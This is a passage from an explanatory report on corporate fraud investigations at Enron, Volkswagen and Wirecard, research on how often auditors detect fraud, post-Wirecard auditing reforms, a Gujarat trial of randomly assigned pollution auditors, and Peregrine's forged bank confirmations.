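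Later evidence mostly made Enron look worse. Between 2002 and 2004, Kopper, Glisan and Fastow pleaded guilty. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Neal Batson, who could demand papers from Enron's banks. He concluded in 2003 that six accounting techniques had produced 96% of Enron's reported profit for 2000 and had cut its reported debt from $22.1 billion to $10.2 billion. Enron's own corrections had covered only a small part of these amounts.

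Enron released the committee's report in full in February 2002. Ten days later, Powers answered senators' questions about it, while Lay used his constitutional right to remain silent.

### Volkswagen's unpublished findings

Volkswagen's supervisory board, which oversees the managers who run the company, hired the American law firm Jones Day in September 2015, after the EPA accused the company. The firm had to establish the facts, but it also advised Volkswagen and represented it before American prosecutors. Its lawyers collected documents across the group and interviewed hundreds of employees. Volkswagen promised most kinds of staff that it would not dismiss them if they came forward by the end of November 2015, and about 50 people came forward.

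Volkswagen had said it would publish interim findings in April 2016, but that month it decided not to, saying publication would be too risky during its talks with the American authorities. In 2017 its chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, told shareholders that Jones Day had not written a final report and would not do so. The company referred them instead to the statement of facts in its American plea agreement, which drew on the firm's work.

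The statement resulted from the inquiry, and American prosecutors also set the criminal penalty about 20% below the bottom of their guideline range, partly because Volkswagen had cooperated. But the statement left open what the top board knew. Volkswagen had said in March 2016 that, as far as it knew, employees below the top board had decided to use the software. Without Jones Day's findings, outsiders could not check whether that was a fair summary.

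In 2021, after an inquiry by another law firm, Volkswagen's supervisory board concluded that Martin Winterkorn had breached his duty of care. It said that from 27 July 2015, the day of the managers' briefing, he should have had the use of the software investigated promptly and fully. Winterkorn denied this.

In March 2017, before Volkswagen had published the findings of its internal inquiry, German prosecutors investigating Audi's three-litre diesels searched Jones Day's Munich office and took 185 folders and a large amount of electronic data. Volkswagen, Jones Day and some of its lawyers complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which told the prosecutors not to use the files until it had ruled.

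The court rejected the complaints in June 2018. German law specially protects the files a lawyer keeps for a client who is accused in the same case, but the Munich prosecutors were not investigating Volkswagen itself. The judges also said that protecting every company's internal inquiry would invite abuse, because a company could move evidence to its lawyers or hand it over selectively. Jones Day could not rely on the German constitution's basic rights because it was headquartered in the United States. The ruling gave prosecutors the files but did not make them public.

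### EY's investigation of the Indian purchase

In 2015 Wirecard agreed to pay a Mauritius fund 216 million euros for a group of Indian payment companies, plus up to 110 million if they met profit targets. The fund had bought the main company, Hermes, only weeks earlier for about 35 million. The gap was large, though the two prices are not directly comparable because Wirecard was also buying other businesses.

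In 2016 an EY audit partner in India warned the firm that, according to Hermes's finance chief, senior Wirecard managers had a stake in the fund. If so, they would share in the extra 110 million euros and had a motive to inflate Hermes's profits. The partner also reported that the finance chief had asked him what "personal compensation" he would want for accepting the revenue. A second EY partner supported the first partner's account.

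Rödl & Partner reconstructed the investigation that followed, called Project Ring, from EY's files. Wirecard's finance chief, Burkhard Ley, offered to disclose his personal finances, but four days later, on 12 September 2016, he withdrew the offer and said he would not agree to interviews. Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic unit the same day. The allegation concerned senior management, so the board that commissioned the inquiry included possible suspects. The unit was to test a sample of transactions and review the e-mails of at least one employee. A check on managers' financial interests was optional.

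Wirecard then failed for months to supply reliable data. By April 2017 the forensic team had found signs that someone had deliberately raised Hermes's profits without a clear reason. The team had not interviewed anyone or reviewed any e-mails about the other three allegations: that managers had a stake in the fund, that Wirecard's head of accounting had directed the false entries, and that Hermes's finance chief had offered a bribe.

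EY's auditors nevertheless approved the 2016 accounts, relying largely on management's statements. The head of accounting was among those who signed a statement denying any stake in the fund. The auditors also accepted a calculation of "earnings before interest and tax" that included some interest and tax, which they estimated raised the payment to the fund by 13.6 million euros.

Jan Marsalek wanted to stop the project in autumn 2017, but it continued until April 2018 and ended without the planned interviews. The forensic team told the management board that it had found transactions and connections that might support the allegations, but that it had neither confirmed nor refuted them. Nobody had established who owned the fund. The audit team recorded no effect on the accounts, and investors had seen only clean audit opinions.

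### A two-page summary of the Singapore inquiry

Wirecard hired Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm, in spring 2018 to look into the allegations that Pav Gill was investigating. The firm's preliminary report from May 2018 has sections on possible forgery, falsified accounts, corruption and money laundering. Gill has said that Marsalek then took control of the inquiry.

The Financial Times revealed the investigation in January 2019. Wirecard replied that an internal inquiry had found no evidence and that the allegations might reflect "personal animosity" between employees. Markus Braun had given EY nearly the same explanation for the Indian allegations two years earlier. According to *Wirecard says probes find no evidence of criminal misconduct*, the law firm had written that it had made no "conclusive findings of criminal misconduct" so far and was still working. Braun nevertheless told analysts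 that "we consider the whole issue as resolved", according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard reveals investigation into accounting allegations*.

On 26 March 2019 Wirecard announced the law firm's findings. The company had wrongly recorded 2.5 million euros of revenue in 2017, and some employees in Singapore might face criminal charges. But the lawyers had found no corruption, no circular payments and no criminal liability at headquarters. Wirecard's shares rose more than 30% that day, according to DW's *Wirecard stocks jump after corruption charges are cleared* (2019).

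The lawyers had seen only the information about specific transactions that the company chose to give them. Bloomberg's *Wirecard's Attempt to Move Beyond Scandal Risks Falling Short* reported that Wirecard released a two-page summary and had no plans to publish the rest. Braun said, "The market has now full transparency."

A clean result is stronger evidence of honesty when the investigation was thorough. If an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is committing fraud, a clean result from an inquiry that catches 90% of frauds and never accuses an honest company lowers that chance to about 9%. If the inquiry catches only 10% of frauds, the chance falls only to about 47%. Rajah & Tann's work may have been sound on the transactions it covered, but it provided almost no evidence about the partner business, where most of the fraud was. Wirecard arranged the SoftBank deal and sold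 its bonds in the six months after the summary appeared.

Singapore courts later confirmed part of the suspicion. In June 2023 they jailed two former Wirecard finance employees for taking money from the company.

### KPMG's special audit

Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG on 31 October 2019, two weeks after the Financial Times published the internal customer lists. The company promised to publish the results. The contract covered the partner business and advances to shops from 2016 to 2018, as well as the Singapore allegations. The supervisory board later added the Indian purchase.

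KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) states that KPMG chose its own methods and reported only to Wirecard's supervisory board. KPMG did not have to judge the accounts as a whole, assess whether anyone had broken the law or look for wrongdoing elsewhere. It interviewed representatives of Wirecard's partners but could not compel them to produce anything.

KPMG wanted to trace card payments from the shops through the partners to the escrow accounts. For 2016 to 2018 it received no transaction data, no contracts between the partners and the shops, and no statements from the bank that supposedly held the money. Wirecard said the partners controlled the older data and the first trustee no longer answered. The only payments from the partners that KPMG could verify were 85 million euros paid into ordinary accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It found no adequate proof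 that the partners had paid about 1 billion euros into escrow.

KPMG found that every quarter, Wirecard's accountants changed the balance in the books to the figure in the trustee's latest letter. The books therefore matched the letters exactly, but the match gave no independent support to either figure.

Wirecard also delivered documents months late, mostly as electronic copies, and repeatedly postponed interviews. It told KPMG that it had kept no formal minutes of its meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. But on 23 April 2020, four days before the report, EY gave KPMG such minutes. KPMG did not have time to check whether documents that arrived so late were genuine.

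KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether Wirecard's partner revenue existed in the reported amounts, and called this an "obstacle to the investigation". The finding was alarming because a real business of this size should have left plenty of evidence. But it did not prove fraud, since a disorganised company with uncooperative partners might have left the same gaps in the evidence.

Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG's early tests found that their totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%. The close match proved little, because the records came from Wirecard's own system, and a computer can easily generate records that add up to a chosen total. KPMG planned further checks against bank payments and with the shops. The business had probably never existed, so the records were probably invented too.

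In April 2020, days before KPMG's report was due, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of balance sheet manipulation. It repeated this on the morning of 28 April in the notice *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), where it admitted that KPMG had not obtained all the data but blamed "increased forensic requirements". The report itself came out later that day, and Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter.

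On 3 May, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) said the revenue had been verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". This was true only in that EY had approved the accounts, using the same kind of evidence that KPMG found insufficient. In June, prosecutors searched Wirecard's offices on suspicion that its announcements before KPMG's report had misled investors.

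KPMG was less sceptical about the other allegations. It judged EY's extra work on Singapore appropriate and saw no sign of circular payments in India, but it relied heavily on documents from Wirecard and could not identify the Mauritius fund's owner.

### When an inquiry exposed the fraud and when it bought time

| Inquiry | Reported to | Main gap | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson & Elkins, 2001 | Enron's chairman and general counsel | The accounting | Nothing at the time |
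| Powers committee, 2001–02 | Enron's board | Fastow's evidence, other businesses | Full report |
| Jones Day, 2015–17 | Volkswagen's supervisory board | Unknown to outsiders | No report |
| EY's Project Ring, 2016–18 | Wirecard's management board | Interviews and e-mails | Nothing at the time |
| Rajah & Tann, 2018–19 | Wirecard | All but selected transactions | Two-page summary |
| KPMG, 2019–20 | Wirecard's supervisory board | Data held by banks and partners | Report without confidential annexes |

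None of these inquiries was the first to reveal a fraud. The Powers committee came closest, because it explained deals that Enron had only begun to disclose. It started late, when regulators were already involved and the board had little to gain by protecting Fastow. Jones Day also started late, after Volkswagen had confessed. The Vinson & Elkins, Project Ring and Rajah & Tann inquiries took place while managers could still hope to keep the matter quiet, and all three gave the companies more time.

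KPMG's audit let Wirecard tell critics for six months to wait for the result. But KPMG's questions also revealed the move of the escrow accounts to Manila, which led EY to demand the confirmations and the test transfer that ended the fraud.

The scope of the investigation mattered most at Enron. The company's own records contained the Raptor contracts, so investigators who had permission to study them and the help of an independent accountant could see what was wrong. Wirecard's records were false, so wider access to them would not have helped much. Its investigators needed answers from banks, card companies and shops, and KPMG's report was inconclusive mainly because the firm could not get those answers.

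It also helps if investigators report to someone other than the suspects. Project Ring made little progress in 19 months under Wirecard's management board, whereas KPMG could complain to the supervisory board about missing documents. But the managers still controlled most of those documents. If KPMG's report had not been published, they would also have controlled what investors learned about its findings, as they did with the Singapore inquiry.

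### The case for letting a company investigate itself

Even a false accusation can ruin a company, so the company has a legitimate reason to check it quickly and privately. The Powers committee reported on Enron in three months, while the criminal trials took years. A company can also order its staff in many countries to hand over documents, which a foreign prosecutor often cannot do. Volkswagen's promise not to dismiss people who came forward probably encouraged some to talk.

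A company that hires lawyers to investigate can claim legal privilege, the client's right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. In the United States, since the Supreme Court's 1981 ruling in *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, this privilege can cover a company lawyer's interviews with ordinary employees. The argument for it is that a company will investigate more honestly if it does not have to hand every interview to people who are suing it. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and prosecutors can still question the same employees.

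Legal privilege belongs to the company, so managers can release a favourable summary and withhold the rest, although doing so may weaken the protection. Employees who speak to the company's lawyer cannot stop the company from giving their statements to prosecutors. A law firm that must both investigate and defend its client, as Jones Day did, may have reasons to avoid asking some questions. A fast inquiry can do more harm than a slow one if investors mistake its limited findings for complete ones.

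Keeping an inquiry confidential is easier to defend while it is under way than after it ends. A company can protect witnesses and trade secrets, as KPMG did by moving some details to annexes, and still publish the scope, the evidence it refused or failed to provide, and the conclusions. It should commit to publishing these before it knows the result. Volkswagen's change of mind suggests that the investigator, rather than the company, should have the right to publish.

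## How often auditors find fraud, and the rules since Wirecard

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how well auditors detect fraud. The public hears about the frauds auditors missed, but rarely about the accounts they made companies correct before publication. Researchers have tried to measure detection more fairly by recording who exposed known frauds and estimating how many frauds nobody exposed.

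### Who exposes fraud

The best-known count of alleged frauds at large American companies comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the Journal of Finance in 2010. The researchers started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some cases may have been mistakes or gross negligence rather than fraud.

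The economists then read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed each one. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, rather than Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron. In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's own managers or board exposed the problem. Employees did so in 17% of these, short sellers in 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators in 13% each. Auditors accounted for 10.5%, or about 16 cases, and the SEC for 7%. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7% and the journalists' rose to 24%.

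Auditors had little to gain by speaking up. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Some of these auditors resigned, so the gap overstates how often companies punished them.

Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after SAS 99, the American fraud standard of 2002. This is encouraging, but the standard arrived just after Enron and WorldCom, when every auditor had reason to be more careful. The whole sample also includes only about 16 detections by auditors, so a few more or fewer would change the result considerably.

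The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports a much lower figure in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). External audit uncovered only 2% of the 2,402 cases that ACFE members submitted from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% and internal audit 15%.

The two studies cover different kinds of fraud. About 90% of the ACFE's cases involved an employee stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false accounts. The median loss was $104,000, which would rarely be material in the accounts of a large company. The ACFE also records how the organisation first found the fraud, whereas the economists recorded who made it public. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely auditors would be to detect another fraud like Enron's.

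Neither figure measures the chance that an auditor will catch a given fraud. To estimate that, researchers also need to know how many frauds never become public.

### What Andersen's collapse revealed about hidden fraud

The same economists estimated this number in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for another fraud like Enron's. Other companies did not face the same scrutiny.

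Suppose that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Then:

share of frauds normally caught = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Auditors exposed 21 of these, either directly or by qualifying their opinion on the accounts. The published ratio implies that 7 were at former Andersen clients (1.98% of that group) and 14 at other companies (0.58%). Comparing the two rates, auditors on this measure normally expose about 29% of the frauds they would expose under intense scrutiny.

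Seven cases are very few, so Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation with other measures. The largest group was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The researchers left out corrections of clerical errors.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated share normally caught |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for fraud | 63 | 47% |
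| SEC enforcement over accounts | 59 | 52% |

They consider the first two measures the most reliable, because new auditors would be more likely to find false accounts than, say, a price-fixing scheme. Together, these two measures give a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing this by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are caught, gives the paper's main result, that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud at any time. But the 3.4% comes from shareholder lawsuits, and the paper's estimate of the share caught for that type of fraud is 47%, which gives 7%. The economists prefer 10% because they think the extra scrutiny missed many of the frauds behind such lawsuits.

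The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies is hard to accept after Enron, Waste Management and WorldCom. The economists' earlier paper cited research showing that Andersen's audits were known to have deteriorated before Enron. If its clients committed fraud 50% more often than other companies, the share of frauds normally caught would be 0.33 × 1.5, or about half.

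The later paper tests this assumption in several ways. From 1998 to 2000, auditors exposed frauds at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies. This is not conclusive, because a poor auditor would also expose fewer of its clients' frauds. Statistical scores based on suspicious patterns in accounts are better evidence, and Andersen's clients did not score as riskier. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

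They also removed one industry at a time and say the results barely changed. This is true of restatements, but the estimate for frauds that auditors exposed doubles from 29% to 59% and is no longer statistically significant when communications and transport companies are removed. Andersen's clients in that group included WorldCom, so a few frauds in one troubled industry may explain much of the 29% figure.

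The estimate assumes that every fraud at a former Andersen client came out, which is almost certainly false. If only 80% did, the share of frauds normally caught would be about a quarter instead of a third. Some Andersen partners moved to the new audit firm and kept their clients, which may have weakened the new scrutiny. Regulators and auditors also became more alert at other companies after Enron, so the comparison group does not quite reflect normal times. These problems make the estimated detection rate too high, but if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, that would make it too low.

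An earlier version of the paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. The figure of "a third" is therefore rough. A substantial share of fraud still probably stayed hidden, since all four measures suggest this.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how often auditors expose fraud. Auditors were the first to expose about 16 of the 216 known cases, or 7%. If the known cases were a third of the total, auditors publicly exposed between 2% and 3% of all such frauds, although every one of these companies had an auditor. The estimate is a little unfair to auditors because about a third of the known cases involved hiding some other illegal activity rather than falsifying accounts, and because it leaves out frauds that auditors stopped quietly.

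### Deficient audits and missed frauds

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, publishes more recent figures. It checks whether the auditor had enough evidence to support the opinion in each audit it reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviewed audits that failed this test, as reported by Ho and Flook (2026) in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

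| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The four largest firms, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% the year before.

An audit can be deficient without missing a fraud. If an auditor forgets to confirm an honest company's bank balance, the audit is deficient but the accounts are right. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts contain a serious misstatement. An inspector may also find nothing wrong with an audit that missed a fraud because of a convincing forgery.

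The rates also do not describe audits in general. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it reviews because they look risky, and it reviewed only 64 at each Big Four firm in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, warns in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may therefore not be comparable between firms or years. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to the good results the firms now celebrate.

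*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions the latest improvement. It calculates that the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% had only a 1 in 14,000 chance of being luck. This rules out chance only if the PCAOB selected audits in much the same way in both years. The post suggests that the board, or the SEC above it, may have removed some findings before publication. Accounting firms can challenge a draft report in private. The four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas all four had the same date the year before.

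The evidence for interference is circumstantial. While the 2025 inspections were still under way, the board's acting chair, George Botic, said he expected deficiency rates to fall again but that it was too early to say by how much, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. His remark therefore supports an improvement, but not one of this size. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which is consistent with either better auditing or a more lenient inspector.

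The post also complained that the board had not explained the improvement. In October the board reported on its 2025 inspections, saying that audit quality had continued to improve (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). But the law keeps the draft findings secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with the published ones.

### Germany's reform of 2021

Germany responded to Wirecard with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, most of which took effect on 1 July 2021. Before the scandal, a private body examined listed companies' accounts first, and it relied on the companies to cooperate. Since January 2022 the regulator BaFin has done this work alone. It can demand documents and question people, including a company's auditors, and it can search premises with a judge's permission. These powers would have helped with Wirecard only if BaFin had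 wanted to use them, and in 2019 it was pursuing the company's critics.

The Act also bars an accounting firm from auditing the same listed company for more than ten years. Previously a company could keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it invited competing bids after the first ten. The partner in charge must now change after five years instead of seven. The ten-year limit would have removed EY from Wirecard only near the end of the fraud. But the Andersen study gives some support to the idea behind the limit, since a new auditor has less reason to defend old opinions.

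The Act also raised the cap on a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client from 4 million to 16 million euros per audit, and removed it for gross negligence. If this had applied to the Wirecard audits, the insolvency administrator could have recovered more than the cap by proving gross negligence, without having to prove intent. The profession warned that unlimited liability could drive smaller firms out of the market and leave companies with even fewer auditors to choose from.

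### New standards for confirmations and fraud

The PCAOB adopted AS 2310, the American standard on confirmations, in September 2023, and it applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by third parties, auditors must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, for example by logging into a bank's system. The previous standard had no such requirement for cash. Auditors must also choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves, which makes it harder for a client to divert the requests, as Parmalat did.

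AS 2310 did not cover Wirecard's audits in Germany, but it addresses EY's failure to get an answer from the bank itself. An auditor in EY's position might still argue that the trustee was the third party holding the cash. Under the standard, auditors must consider whether a reply is reliable. Letters like those from Wirecard's trustee should fail that test, but this depends on the auditor's judgement.

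Outside the United States, many auditors will soon follow a revised version of ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, published in July 2025, five years after Wirecard collapsed. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies the first audits under it will cover 2027, with opinions in early 2028.

The revised standard sets out the auditor's duties before the limits of an audit, and explains that those limits do not reduce the duties. Auditors who suspect fraud must find out how the company investigated it, and must question managers senior to the people involved. They must also learn about any whistleblowing system the company has, which is sensible because employees expose many frauds. In audits of listed companies, the auditor must say more in the published report about fraud risks that needed significant attention.

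Because these rules deal with suspected fraud, they help less when the auditor suspects the wrong thing. They would have pressed EY to look harder at Wirecard's secret inquiry into its Singapore office, but not necessarily at the escrow accounts.

### The American inspector in 2026

The PCAOB, which inspects American auditors, has become weaker. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of its members, cut the board's budget and made it reduce its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

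The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul both its inspections and QC 1000, a new standard on how accounting firms control the quality of their work, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. QC 1000 requires firms to assess their own quality controls every year and report the results to the board. The board had already postponed the standard by a year, and it now takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*).

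Inspectors still find many problems outside the largest firms. They found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Most of the 2025 inspections of listed companies' auditors covered accounts for 2024, so they cannot show whether AS 2310 is working.

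### Should auditors have to hunt for fraud?

Even the revised standards ask auditors to look for fraud only as part of checking the accounts. Some reformers want auditors to do more. Donald Brydon, who reviewed British auditing for the government in 2019, recommended training auditors in forensic accounting and making it clear that they must take all reasonable steps to detect serious fraud. In 2023 the PCAOB proposed that auditors look more actively for signs that a client had broken the law. The two accountants on its five-member board voted against the proposal, partly because of the cost. The board put it on hold in late 2024.

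Opponents say that investigating every client as a suspect would be expensive and would mostly burden honest companies. They add that conspirators could defeat the extra checks anyway.

The Andersen study weakens the claim that auditors already find most of the fraud they could. Auditors exposed frauds at former Andersen clients about 3.4 times as often as at other companies, although this figure is based on seven cases. The frauds had existed when Andersen was the auditor, and the new auditors had no special legal powers. But journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies, so the study cannot show how much a new duty on auditors would achieve by itself, or which extra checks would be worth paying for.

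Dyck and colleagues also estimate that fraud cost shareholders of American companies $254 billion in 2004, while complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost $19.9 billion. On these figures, the Act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%. By the same reasoning, extra audit work costing $5 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced that share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

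But this argument depends on preventing fraud as well as finding it. The same estimates put the loss at 25% of a company's share value when a fraud comes out and 11% when it stays hidden, so exposing more frauds without deterring any would increase the measured losses, at least at first. A stricter duty might deter managers who expect to be caught, but neither study measures how many.

The objection about collusion holds for some checks but not others. More letters from Wirecard's trustee would not have helped, but EY's test transfer worked as a check. A regulator could test such methods by requiring them in a random sample of audits and comparing the results and costs with those of other audits. The sample would need to be large because serious frauds are rare, and the trial would need to last several years because many frauds take that long to come out.

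## Changing who picks, pays and checks the inspector, 2009 to 2026

Inspection methods are easier to test on pollution than on accounting fraud, because most factories produce some pollution and anyone with the right equipment can measure it again. In 2009 the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, let four economists test what happens when a factory no longer picks or pays its own inspector. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

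### Audits too cheap to be real

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The court's safeguards included limiting audit firms to three years in a row with the same client and letting the board strike off auditors who filed false reports.

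Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit. Taking all the required readings at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists left 240 of them in the usual system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these 233 plants had to accept an auditor assigned at random. A central fund, raised for the study, paid these auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

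In the second year the economists also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20% chance of a repeat visit to each plant is a stronger threat to an auditor with several clients than to an auditor with one. An auditor who invented results for ten plants would have had an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit, assuming the visits were independent.

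### More honest reports and less pollution

At the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants in the usual system. Auditors there had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of the plants, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Careless mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the limit, so carelessness can't explain this pattern.

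Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from the trial attracting firms that were more honest.

The economists measured pollution at all the plants again in mid-2011. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty comparison plants made the difference larger. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had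 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, at 60% against 57%, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of the cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

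### How far the result applies elsewhere

The economists introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat visits, or the reverse. The bonuses may have had an effect of their own, because reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group just as the bonuses began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, since auditors could keep the money without changing their reports. Repeat visits alone would have left auditors wanting a reputation for leniency among the plants that hired them.

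The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn this. In this view, the usual system was so bad that almost any reform would have looked good beside it, and some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. People could have predicted the direction of the result, but not its size. The comparison is also fairer than it looks, because companies around the world still hire their own financial auditors. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors.

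Financial auditors are harder to rotate and check than pollution testers. An auditor may need a year or more to learn a large company's books, and assigning a new one every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. A second auditor can repeat a stock count or ask a bank for a balance again, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a complicated deal like Enron's Raptors belongs on the company's accounts. Accuracy bonuses would be hard to award for such judgments because there is no agreed answer to compare them with.

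The trial also lasted only two years, which gave the plants and auditors little time to find ways of corrupting the engineers.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Simply inspecting plants more often seems to be worse value. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes extra inspections as costly because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

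### Peregrine's post office box

A firm can still fool an independent inspector if it controls the inspector's mail. Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker based in Cedar Falls, Iowa, kept customers' money in an account at US Bank. Both Peregrine's auditor and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own regulator, wrote to the bank to check the balance. Peregrine had hired the auditor, but it could not choose or dismiss the NFA.

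Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, had the bank send its statements directly to him. He then made false ones with Photoshop, scanners and ordinary printers, according to slides by Brian Fox (2012), who founded the electronic confirmation service mentioned earlier. Wasendorf gave the bank's address as a post office box he had rented in Cedar Falls. The NFA sent its letters there, and he filled in false balances, forged the signatures and mailed them back, according to Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*.

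The auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, also wrote to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, found that she had let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the request and identify the recipient (*Release Number 6675-13*, 2013). She and the NFA seemed to have separate confirmations of the balance, but Wasendorf had written both.

In 2012 the NFA insisted on confirming the balance electronically. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*, which relies on the company that sells the service, reports that Wasendorf resisted but gave in. On 9 July he attempted suicide, leaving a signed confession in his car. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* reports that he wrote that the forgeries had started nearly 20 years earlier. The account held about $5 million, and at least $200 million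 of customers' money was missing. Wasendorf pleaded guilty and in January 2013 received a 50-year prison sentence.

An auditor can't tell from a letter alone whether someone at the bank wrote it, because a careful forgery has the same wording, letterhead and signature. But the auditor can control where the request goes. An electronic service establishes in advance who at the bank may answer, so the client only gives permission and never supplies an address. An auditor who uses paper can get much of the same protection by looking up the bank's address independently and phoning to check the reply.

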